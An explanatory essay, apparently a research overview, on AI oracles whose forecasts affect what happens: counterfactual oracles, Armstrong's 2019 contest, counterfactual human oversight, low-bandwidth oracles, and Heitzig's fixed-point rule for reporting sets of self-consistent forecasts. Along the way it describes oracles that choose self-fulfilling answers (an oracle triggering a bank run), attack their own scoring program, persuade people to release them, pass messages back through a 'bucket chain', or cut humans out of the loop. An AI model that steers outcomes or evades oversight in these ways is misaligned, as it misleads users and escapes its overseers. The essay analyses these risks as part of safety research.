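for every possible announcement p. In other words, once we know what the authorities decided, the announcement makes no further difference. There is then one correct forecast for each decision, whatever the oracle announces.

This can fail in two ways. People who read an alarming forecast may stay home without waiting for the authorities, so the announcement affects infections other than through the authorities' decision. Or the authorities may act on information the oracle doesn't have, such as confidential reports from hospitals. If they impose distancing after a mild forecast, those reports were probably bad, so more infections are likely than if they had imposed it after an alarming forecast. The correct forecast given distancing then depends on what the oracle announced.

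A counterfactual oracle also needs scores for both decisions. After an erasure, the authorities would sometimes have to impose distancing and sometimes not, preferably deciding by coin toss. A government seems unlikely to agree to this in an epidemic, though it might for something minor like the wording of a tax reminder.

### What rare erasures cost

At an erasure rate of 1 in 1,000, Alice has to ask about a million questions before the oracle has 1,000 scored answers to learn from. If she asks 100 questions a day, this takes 27 years. A higher rate shortens the wait but withholds more of her answers.

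| Erasure rate | Questions needed for 1,000 scores | Time at 100 questions a day | Share of answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2,000 | 20 days | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 2.7 years | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 27 years | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 2,700 years | 0.001% |

(These times don't include the wait for each outcome.)

Alice has to leave 1,000 answers unread to get 1,000 scores, whatever the rate. The rate determines only how quickly this happens. It therefore makes sense to start with a high rate, while the oracle's answers aren't very useful, and lower it as the oracle improves. The disadvantage is that a low rate makes the oracle slow to adjust when the world changes.

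The oracle may also learn from unscored rounds. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano expects a sophisticated system that learns from both labelled and unlabelled cases to need about as much data as one that learns without labels. If he is right, such a system might need far fewer than 1,000 scores.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule for asking several questions within one erasure event, which adds up the separate scores, lets the oracle get more scores without the user losing more of the answers she wants. If Alice puts her 100 daily questions under one coin, the oracle still gets a score for one answer in 1,000 on average. But she can add 10,000 routine questions about the weather, shipping and grocery prices, whose answers she doesn't need. When the coin erases that day's answers, the oracle gets 10,100 scores and Alice loses only the 100 answers she wanted. The hospital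 can do the same with one trial by asking about survival, side effects and length of stay.

Grouping related questions also prevents an answer that is read from affecting the events that a hidden answer is about. If Alice reads a gloomy forecast for one bank while the coin hides the forecast for a neighbouring bank, depositors at the second bank may panic anyway.

But scores from the same day are less informative than scores from many different days, because a single storm or market crash can affect hundreds of them. The scores also arrive irregularly. If each day's coin toss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an erasure, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 days will pass without one.

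### The 2019 contest

Armstrong ran his contest to find questions that were safe and useful under these restrictions. He set aside $350 for the best counterfactual question and $350 for the best question for a low-bandwidth oracle (his other design, which picks its answer from a short list). The other $300 was for promising ideas that didn't quite work. Entries closed on 31 August 2019. After seeing some of them, he added that entrants had to decide how long an episode would last and how to calculate the score by its end. Entrants generally couldn't use other oracles on the same problem.

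One of his sample entries asked what Google's share price would be a month later. The score would be the squared error, and the programmers would not ask any oracle the same question again during that month.

He also showed how to get advice about a choice. Suppose funders want to support the best of a million AI safety projects. They commit to picking two teams at random after an erasure, funding both for a year and then judging which did better. The oracle has to name the team it expects to outperform the others most consistently. The random choice prevents the funders' preferences from affecting the result, but on average they will pick the team the oracle named in only two of every million erasures. It would be more practical for the oracle to rate all the teams and be scored on its ratings of the two that received money.

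Some entries fitted the design well. One asked the oracle to answer every question that would be settled by a certain date on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and scored it by the points the site would have awarded. Metaculus settles its questions anyway, so nobody has to arrange anything after an erasure.

Another entrant wanted the oracle to predict the votes of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public spend months hearing from experts and debating a law. His example was the Irish assembly of 99 citizens that considered abortion. The oracle would lose points for each vote it got wrong. He expected a forecast of what ordinary people would decide after careful thought, not superhuman wisdom, and suggested that the exercise could also test how well an AI understands human morality.

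Other entries broke the conditions. One proposed commissioning a book to raise support for life-extension research and having the oracle predict its text. The oracle's reward would depend on how far the finished book shifted public opinion. But after an erasure, the public reads the book that people wrote, so the shift and the reward are the same whatever the oracle predicted, and the oracle has no reason to predict accurately. The entrant could have fixed this by basing the reward on how closely the prediction matched the human-written book.

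Another entrant wanted to ask the oracle for useful advice and promise it a reward in the distant future, once people had become too powerful for it to harm. Armstrong pointed to his rule that the oracle must get its score by the end of the episode. An oracle that worked for such a promise would also be one that cares about what happens after its episode.

Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Dai won the counterfactual prize, which any one of several of his entries would have earned. He also shared the low-bandwidth prize with William_S. Dai's low-bandwidth proposal was to ask where police should search for evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned, and to reward the oracle according to what they found. William_S suggested asking which line of criticism of a plan most deserved attention. People would spend equal time on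 the oracle's choice and on a random alternative, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful.

The largest of the smaller prizes, $150, went to the discovery of the bucket chain, by which a future AI's messages could travel back through overlapping oracles. This was an objection to counterfactual oracles in general.

### Predicting work that nobody has done

According to Armstrong, the best counterfactual entries used the oracle to speed up difficult human work by reporting what people would have achieved if they had done it themselves. In one entry, Dai proposed asking the oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, over some future period. If an erasure hides the prediction, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program later compares the prediction with the posts that received the most votes. Otherwise,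 the researchers can read the predicted posts immediately.

Dai argued that this could greatly accelerate research while remaining safe, because the oracle would only show people posts like those they would have written themselves. He generalised the idea to newspapers and scientific journals in an entry called "Plagiarize the future". Another participant proposed that people wait a week after any erasure and then write their past selves the most useful message they can, drawing on what has happened in the meantime. The oracle would have to predict this message.

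Researchers who have read a predicted post won't write it again, so reading the prediction almost guarantees that it won't come true. This doesn't matter, because they wanted the work itself rather than a forecast of what would appear on the website.

The scoring is harder. Dai noted that if the program that measures similarity isn't secure, the oracle might produce text that attacks it, and people might have to fall back on a simpler measure. Even a secure program can favour the wrong text. Suppose researchers are equally likely to write either of two reports, and the program gives an exact match a similarity of 1 and the two reports a similarity of 0.2 to each other. Predicting either report gives an expected score of 0.6. A blend with a similarity of 0.7 to both reports gives 0.7, so the oracle outputs the blend, which no researcher would have written. This weakens Dai's argument for safety,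 which relies on readers getting something a person might have produced.

A counterfactual oracle can deliver a year's work in an afternoon, but the work is only as good as what people would have done in that year. To go further, people have to use the oracle repeatedly. In one contest entry, a candidate prepares for a political debate by asking the oracle to predict it. After studying the prediction, she asks for a new one, and continues until she consistently wins the predicted debates or an erasure occurs. Each new prediction describes a debate for which she has studied all the previous predictions. Researchers could do the same with predicted papers, although any mistakes would carry over from one round to the next.

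Dai's most ambitious entry, "Superintelligent Agents", had the oracle predict what action a committee of people would recommend, and a machine would then carry it out. The committee could recommend asking the oracle further questions, such as what would happen if the next action were X. The oracle and the predicted committee could together compare the predicted results of several actions and choose one, so they would behave like an agent that acts much faster than people can.

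This gives up much of the safety of a system that only answers questions. It also creates a problem with scoring, because to score a prediction of what would happen after X, people have to do X when there is an erasure. If the committee asks about a thousand disastrous actions to rule them out, and the erasure rate is 1 in 1,000, it should expect to carry out one of them.

### Christiano's human in the counterfactual loop

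Dai acknowledges that predicting people was not a new idea. He describes Christiano's counterfactual oversight as the counterfactual oracle applied to human imitation, with the imitated person overseeing a larger AI system.

Christiano explains the arrangement in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. An autonomous system might trade assets or operate heavy machinery. Before each action, it tosses a coin that lands heads perhaps 0.001% of the time, and it consults a person only on heads. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say after heads and treats that prediction as the person's real feedback. Heads corresponds to the erasure, and the person's feedback is the outcome used to score the prediction.

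This approach needs little human attention overall, so one person can oversee thousands of machines and still spend hours thinking about a decision that a machine made in a second. A committee or even a whole democracy could also serve as the overseer. Christiano argues that if the predictor is good, every failure is either a prediction error or a mistake that a real overseer would also have made.

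He gives two reasons not to reduce the probability of heads to zero. The first is that overseers need practice, since someone who almost never steps in will forget what to do. The second is that the system needs examples to learn from. A capable system may need few, just as a person who has heard a supervisor say "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess what she would think of a plan to drop them.

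Christiano doesn't claim that this makes an uncooperative system safe. A system trying to cut people out of the loop would have many ways to do so, and relying on a predicted person adds another part that can fail. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for him to study this approach at the University of California, Berkeley.

### Heitzig's objection

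Research that the oracle predicts remains useful after people read it, but a probability it gives may not. Heitzig objects that the oracle's premise, that nobody reads the answer, is plainly false by the time anyone can use the answer, and that the person asking intended to read it all along. If the outcome depends on what she believes, the answer describes a world in which she never read it rather than the one she is in.

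His startup example shows how far off the answer can be. With no forecast, the company has a 40% chance of success, so a counterfactual oracle answers 40%. By his reaction curve, the chance falls to about 31% once the founder hears this. She wanted to know what would actually happen to her company, but the oracle's answer describes only what would happen if she and her investors never heard from it.

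Some questions make no sense under the counterfactual premise. If Alice asks how many people will read the oracle's forecast, the oracle correctly answers zero.

Armstrong had conceded much of this in his contest rules, where he warned that a counterfactual answer might mean nothing real to us because it is about a world we don't live in. In his own solution, Heitzig still assumes that people read the answer, and he has the oracle report a set of probabilities.

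### Warnings and reassurances

The objection is weaker when people want a warning. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict a patient's risk of a disease partly so that they can prevent it. If a patient hears that she has a 40% risk of a heart attack, changes her diet and never has a heart attack, that doesn't make the forecast bad.

For warnings like this, a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can be more useful than any forecast of the real outcome. Suppose the chance of a major epidemic is 80% without social distancing and 10% with it, and the authorities impose distancing if the published forecast is at least 50%. Any forecast of 50% or more lowers the real chance to 10%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 80%, so no percentage is correct once the authorities have read it. A counterfactual oracle announces 80%, provided the authorities wouldn't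 have acted without the forecast. They then impose distancing, which reduces the chance to 10%.

That proviso matters because people still act in a world without the forecast. Suppose a town repairs its flood barrier every spring, and the chance of a flood is 2% with the repairs and 30% without them. The oracle learns from years in which the town made the repairs, so it answers 2%. If the council believes this and cancels the repairs to save money, the chance rises to 30% and the forecast is wrong. Heitzig's objection therefore applies fully to reassuring answers. The council should instead ask about the chance of a flood if it cancels the repairs, and must be willing to cancel them in some of the years when an erasure hides the answer.

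Alice can also find out how much the difference between the two worlds matters, by adapting Armstrong's comparison of predictions with and without an erasure. To avoid having to choose between several self-consistent values, she can ask what would happen after people read the counterfactual answer:

| Question | Chance if nobody reads a forecast | Chance after people read that forecast | Gap in percentage points |
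|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an eclipse tomorrow? | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Will the bank fail? | 30% | 24.6% | −5.4 |
| Will Heitzig's startup succeed? | 40% | 31% | −9 |
| Will there be a major epidemic? | 80% | 10% | −70 |

Alice can use the answer as an ordinary forecast when the gap is small, but she should treat it as a description of what she might still change when the gap is large.

She can estimate the gap herself by comparing outcomes in erased and published rounds, though the rarity of erasures limits her precision. With 1,000 erased forecasts about banks that fail roughly 30% of the time, the average effect of publication is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. The average can also hide effects that cancel out, for example if published forecasts calm depositors at half the banks and frighten them at the other half.

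A small gap doesn't prove that an answer is harmless either. It covers only the outcome Alice asked about, so a forecast that leaves a company's profit unchanged might still cause its best engineers to resign. It also measures the effect of only one announcement. If the bank had a 60% chance of failing without a forecast, announcing 60% would produce a gap of zero, but announcing 100% would push the chance of failure to 94.6%.

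## Can an oracle describe the world in which its answer is read without choosing the outcome?

A founder who asks about her startup usually wants to know what will happen after she reads the answer. If there are several answers that would each come true if she read it, an oracle that tries to tell her also helps decide what happens to her company. Some researchers accept this influence and try to take the choice among those answers away from the oracle.

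### A short list of safe answers

The second design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the low-bandwidth oracle, has no erasures. Alice reads every answer, and the oracle gets its reward once the outcome is known. The design is meant to be safe because the oracle can only choose from a list of permitted answers. In the extreme case the list contains only "yes" and "no", and neither is likely to persuade anyone to open the box. For longer answers, Alice can estimate the length of the shortest message that could persuade someone to open it, and permit only shorter ones. If she thinks it would take at least six bits, she can permit every five-bit message, which gives the oracle 32 possible answers.

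The reward supplies the rest of the question. Suppose the list contains n companies, and Alice wants to know whose shares will do best over the next week. She reads the oracle's choice, trades on it if she likes, and ranks the companies at the end of the week. An oracle that named the company with rank r gets a reward of

(n − r)/(n − 1),

which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. The episode then ends. The oracle must care only about this one reward, or it might spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless alone.

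Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest asking an oracle which of many research projects to fund. The funders would support the oracle's choice and one random project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Here the funders test the oracle's choice every time, whereas in the counterfactual version they almost never do. They allow the funders' judgement to be entirely subjective, but it would still be sensible to use judges who don't know which project the oracle picked.

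Restricting an oracle to a short list of possible answers limits what it can say, but its answer can still be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer, or at least questions that are top answer preserving.

The example of the bank with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% can fail this test. Suppose Alice asks whether the bank will fail, and the oracle gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a forecast, the bank has a 30% chance of failing, so the best answer is "no". But if depositors treat "yes" as a forecast of 100% and "no" as a forecast of 0%, the bank fails with probability 94.6% after "yes" and 8.1% after "no", so "yes" is correct 94.6% of the time and "no" 91.9% of the time. The oracle therefore answers "yes", and this one-bit answer starts a run on the bank.

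When a question is top answer preserving, the low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle, but without needing erasures. The design doesn't help with questions whose best answer changes when people read it.

### How would an oracle break a tie?

Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle would need the right values to give whichever self-consistent answer is best for people. Oracles were supposed to avoid the problem of giving an AI the right values.

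Without such an instruction, the choice depends on what the oracle has learned to do. In Rubi and Johannes's example, an event has self-consistent forecasts of 80% and 30%. An oracle that maximises its expected score picks 80%, because the expected quadratic loss is 0.16 instead of 0.21. An oracle that only reports its honest estimate has no reason to pick one over the other, so something else determines its answer, such as which forecast it finds first. Rubi and Johannes consider this kind of selection poorly understood.

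One reason for optimism is that people will tend to find self-consistent answers good enough to go along with. If an oracle predicts that Alice will take a job and regret it, she will probably turn the job down, so the prediction isn't self-consistent. But a prediction of a bank run can still be self-consistent, because a depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw their money has good reason to withdraw hers too.

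*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a contest between forecasters in which one gains exactly what the other loses. With the quadratic score, if they report p and r and the true chance is q, the difference between their expected losses is

[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(r − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)² − (r − q)².

The event's uncertainty, q(1 − q), cancels out, so neither forecaster gains by making the event more predictable. But one of them could still gain by moving q towards its own report and away from its rival's. Under the proposal, they therefore also forecast the outcome conditional on people's reaction, through which a forecast affects events. They would give one chance of failure if depositors rush to withdraw and another if they don't. As with the epidemic forecasts, this works only if the announcement makes no further difference once the reaction is known. Alice also wouldn't learn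 which reaction to expect.

Rubi and Johannes describe another way to get a single answer. The oracle predicts what will happen if people read a forecast from a much simpler system. If the simple system always gives the bank a 50% chance of failing, the oracle's answer is 47.6%. If it always gives 70%, the oracle's answer is 71.8%. The oracle has nothing to choose once the designers have chosen the simple system.

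### Answering with a set

Heitzig lets the oracle report a set of probabilities, known as a credal set. The founder's oracle no longer has to choose between 10% and 90%, because it can include both. But many sets are possible, so Heitzig needs a rule that determines which one the oracle reports.

Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C. The obvious requirement is that C contain f(C). The sets {10%} and {90%} both meet this requirement but have nothing in common, so no acceptable set is contained in all the others, and the oracle would again have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 is always acceptable, but it gives the founder no information.

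The requirement also ignores what readers do with a set. A founder who hears "between 10% and 90%" might settle on 70% and act on that. Heitzig therefore calls a set *strongly self-consistent* if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The right-hand side is the set of every chance of success that could result if people adopted some part of the answer, C′, and acted as if it were the whole answer. The two sides must be equal, so narrowing the answer can't lead to a chance of success outside it, and every value in the answer would result from people adopting some part of it.

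The empty set is also a subset of every answer. Heitzig interprets f(∅) as the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, which is 40% for the startup. Every strongly self-consistent set must therefore contain 40%, so the oracle cannot announce only 10% or only 90%.

### Why a smallest set exists

Define an operator F that turns any set C into the set of results its parts can produce:

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

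A set is strongly self-consistent when F(C) = C. If C lies inside D, every part of C is also a part of D, so F(C) lies inside F(D), however strangely people react to forecasts. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that an operator that preserves inclusion in this way has a smallest fixed point.

To prove this, let M be the overlap of all sets C for which F(C) lies inside C. There is at least one such set, the set of all probabilities.

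1. M lies inside each such C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since this is true for every C, F(M) lies inside M.
2. Applying F again, F(F(M)) lies inside F(M). This makes F(M) one of the sets in the overlap, so M lies inside F(M).

M therefore equals F(M). M is also the smallest strongly self-consistent set, because every such set is one of the sets in the overlap. Heitzig has the oracle report M. He fixes this rule before anyone asks a question, so the oracle has nothing to select. If the answer doesn't influence the outcome, M contains only the ordinary probability.

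The older fixed-point theorems about public forecasts need a reaction curve without jumps, but this one doesn't. In the epidemic example, the authorities act on any forecast of at least 50%, and no single percentage is correct. Heitzig's rule gives the set {10%, 80%}, because silence leads to 80%, announcing 80% leads to 10%, and announcing 10% leads to 80%. If the oracle announces both, the authorities either act or don't, so the resulting probability is still one of the two.

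### The startup, step by step

The oracle can build M from below by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. Heitzig gives the startup a full reaction curve for this purpose. If the oracle announces a single probability p, the chance of success becomes

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

Ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls the result towards 40%. If the announced values have a midpoint m and cover a range of width w, the chance of success is

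f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · g(m) + 0.6w · 0.4.

The first three steps are:

| Step | Values in the set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 30.8%, 40% |
| 3 | 22.7%, 27.3%, 30.8%, 40% |

The 40% in the first step is the outcome when the oracle announces nothing. Announcing 40% leads to 30.8%, which joins the set in the second step. In the third step, announcing 30.8% alone leads to 22.7%, and announcing both 40% and 30.8% leads to 27.3%.

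Continuing this process on a fine grid of probabilities, Heitzig gets every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. A finer grid only produces more gaps. The set doesn't include the optimistic values of 80% and 90%, because the baseline of 40% lies below the unstable value of 80%, so successive reactions move the probability down towards 10%.

Heitzig also describes an *even-handed* version, which reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single value. For the startup, this set is the whole interval from 10% to 90%. It has no gaps and doesn't favour the pessimistic outcome, but it is much less precise.

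The process can also produce values that get closer and closer to a limit without reaching it, so the set of those values may leave out the result they approach. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) notes more generally that the Knaster–Tarski theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary iteration will converge. Heitzig deals with the missing limit by permitting only closed sets, which contain their own limits. If people's reactions also change continuously with the announcement, the steps converge to the right answer.

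Each step can still require a lot of computation, because a set of 20 values has more than a million subsets. For practical use, Heitzig rounds outwards to a finite family of sets. The process must then stop, and the rounded answer is never more precise than the exact one. However, the guaranteed limit on the number of steps can be huge. His formula gives about two trillion for an answer about two quantities between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.01.

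### Reporting an interval

If the answer has to be a single interval, the calculation can become much simpler. Heitzig proves this under two conditions:

- **Monotonicity:** g is continuous, and a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success.
- **No overshoot:** announcing several values never leads to a result outside the range of results that announcing one of them alone could produce.

Let a be the baseline, and let p* be the limit of the sequence a, g(a), g(g(a)) and so on. The smallest strongly self-consistent interval is then the one between a and p*, so the oracle only has to track one number at a time to find it.

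For the startup, the sequence is 40%, 30.8%, 22.7%, 17.0%, 13.6% and so on, approaching 10%. The no-overshoot condition fails for some announcements, but the startup's smallest interval is still 10% to 40%.

For the bank, the sequence falls from 30% towards 10%, as the counterfactual oracles' answers did when Alice was willing to ask again after an erasure. If there is no overshoot, the interval is 10% to 30%. The bank's curve also breaks monotonicity, but only for forecasts below 1%, which don't matter here. Heitzig's method also works for quantities other than probabilities. For Armstrong and O'Rourke's company with a baseline profit of 6, it gives an interval from 6 to 10.5.

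If visible silence has the same effect as an unread answer, one end of each interval is the answer a counterfactual oracle would give. Heitzig rejects that answer because he thinks it describes the wrong world, but his interval still includes it, along with the point that repeated questioning would reach.

He explains why it would be a mistake to end the interval at the *nearest* stable self-consistent value instead. Suppose the startup's baseline were 60%. The nearest stable value is 90%, so the oracle would report 60% to 90%. But a founder who settled on 60% would have a 54.2% chance of success, which is outside the interval. The sequence from 60% leads down to 10%.

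### Leaving the choice to audited code

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the choice to a *scaffold*, a program outside the predictor that decides what to release. The scaffold looks for a self-consistent forecast q, which satisfies

q = Q(failure | books, do(Q̃ = q)),

where Q is the predictor's own estimate and Q̃ is the released forecast. If several values satisfy this equation, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. One permitted criterion is a lower predicted chance of a harm that the designers have specified.

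For the bank, the candidates are 10%, 60% and 90%. If the specified harm is the bank's failure, the scaffold outputs 10%, and that answer comes true. This is a deliberate choice of outcome, but it is written into code that people can read.

If no forecast satisfies the equation, the paper permits the scaffold to release the one that comes closest. In the epidemic example, announcing 50% leads to a 10% chance of an epidemic, a difference of 40 percentage points, while announcing 49% leads to an 80% chance, a difference of 31 points. A scaffold that only minimised the difference would therefore announce 49%, and the authorities would do nothing. The guardrail wouldn't stop this, because it compares releasing a forecast with withholding it, and withholding it also leaves the chance at 80%. To prevent it, the designers would have to give the predicted harm priority over the size of the difference.

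Heitzig leaves outcomes out of his rule because he regards optimising an outside objective as the discretion he wants to remove. Ignoring outcomes can lead to much worse ones. Suppose the bank's baseline is 65%, so his interval runs from 65% to 90%. Under the no-overshoot condition, publishing that interval leaves the bank with at least a 66% chance of failure. The scaffold could instead announce 10%, which would be just as accurate and would probably save the bank.

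He still considers the two approaches complementary and offers his rule as a possible criterion for the scaffold. He acknowledges that they don't fit together perfectly, since the scaffold releases one output and his rule gives a set. He also suggests using sets in the guardrail, which could compare the highest plausible chance of harm with its threshold, then release the answer, withhold it or refer the decision elsewhere.

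### What do the designers still choose?

These rules stop the oracle from selecting an outcome case by case, but the designers' choice of rule can still affect what happens. By Heitzig's formula, the startup has about a 22% chance of success if the oracle reports the smallest set and 41% if it reports the even-handed one. Both sets are strongly self-consistent, and he calls the decision between them a real modelling choice.

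The designers also choose the form of the answer, which he calls the lattice. If they allow any closed set, the founder gets a continuous range with scattered values above it, but if they allow only intervals, she gets 10% to 40%. For the epidemic, requiring an interval would replace two separate possibilities with everything from 10% to 80%, including values that no announcement could produce.

The baseline can matter even more. The bank's threshold is 60%, so a baseline of 59% gives an interval of 10% to 59%, while one of 61% gives 61% to 90%. The designers have to decide what "no answer" means, because depositors might ignore the lack of a forecast that nobody requested, but might panic if an oracle that usually reports on the bank suddenly refused to.

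Which forecast the scaffold announces depends on how its designers define harm. If the harm is that the startup fails, the scaffold would announce 90%, the self-consistent forecast with the lowest chance of failure. If the harm is instead that outside investors lose money, and nobody invests after a forecast of 10%, the scaffold would announce 10%, because investors who put in no money can't lose any. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves it to people to define harm, which it describes as a very difficult normative question.

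Moving these choices to the designers is still an improvement. The designers choose before they know which founder will ask, and other people can examine and challenge their choices, which is much harder to do with a preference hidden inside a neural network. But designers who know which questions people are likely to ask could pick a rule that favours the outcomes they want.

### Reactions that nobody has observed

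All of these rules require estimates of how people would react to answers the oracle never gives, but only the answer it announces can be checked against an outcome. Heitzig lists this as an open question. With whole percentages from 0 to 100, there are 5,151 possible intervals and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible sets, so restricting the answer to intervals reduces both the estimation and the calculation.

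Small errors in estimating the reaction curve can have large effects. For forecasts between 80% and 90%, the startup's curve lies less than half a percentage point above the line where the forecast equals the result. If the predictor underestimated the curve by half a point there, it would conclude that no optimistic forecast was self-consistent. The top of the even-handed answer would fall from 90% to 40%, and the startup's real chance of success would fall from 41% to 22%. Since nobody announces 85%, the mistake might never show up in the data.

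An error like this could also improve the predictor's record. The outcome is easier to predict when the chance of success is 22% than when it is 41%, so an accurate forecast would have an expected quadratic loss of 0.17 instead of 0.24. If developers kept whichever predictor had the lowest loss after deployment, they would favour the one with the error. The oracle would still have nothing to select under Heitzig's rule, but the predictor's mistakes would influence the outcome.

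For this reason, Heitzig requires that the predictor receive no training signal based on which set the search settled on. Consequence-invariant training would also rule out this kind of selection. But customers also choose between companies' oracles, and they may keep the one with the best record without knowing how it achieved that record. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists economic competition among the pressures that could favour forecasters that influence events.

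Announcing random forecasts could supply some of the missing data. This is reasonable when little is at stake, but announcing a 90% chance that the bank will fail would make that its real chance of failing. Laboratory games with small sums of money would be safer, although people may behave differently when their own savings are at risk.
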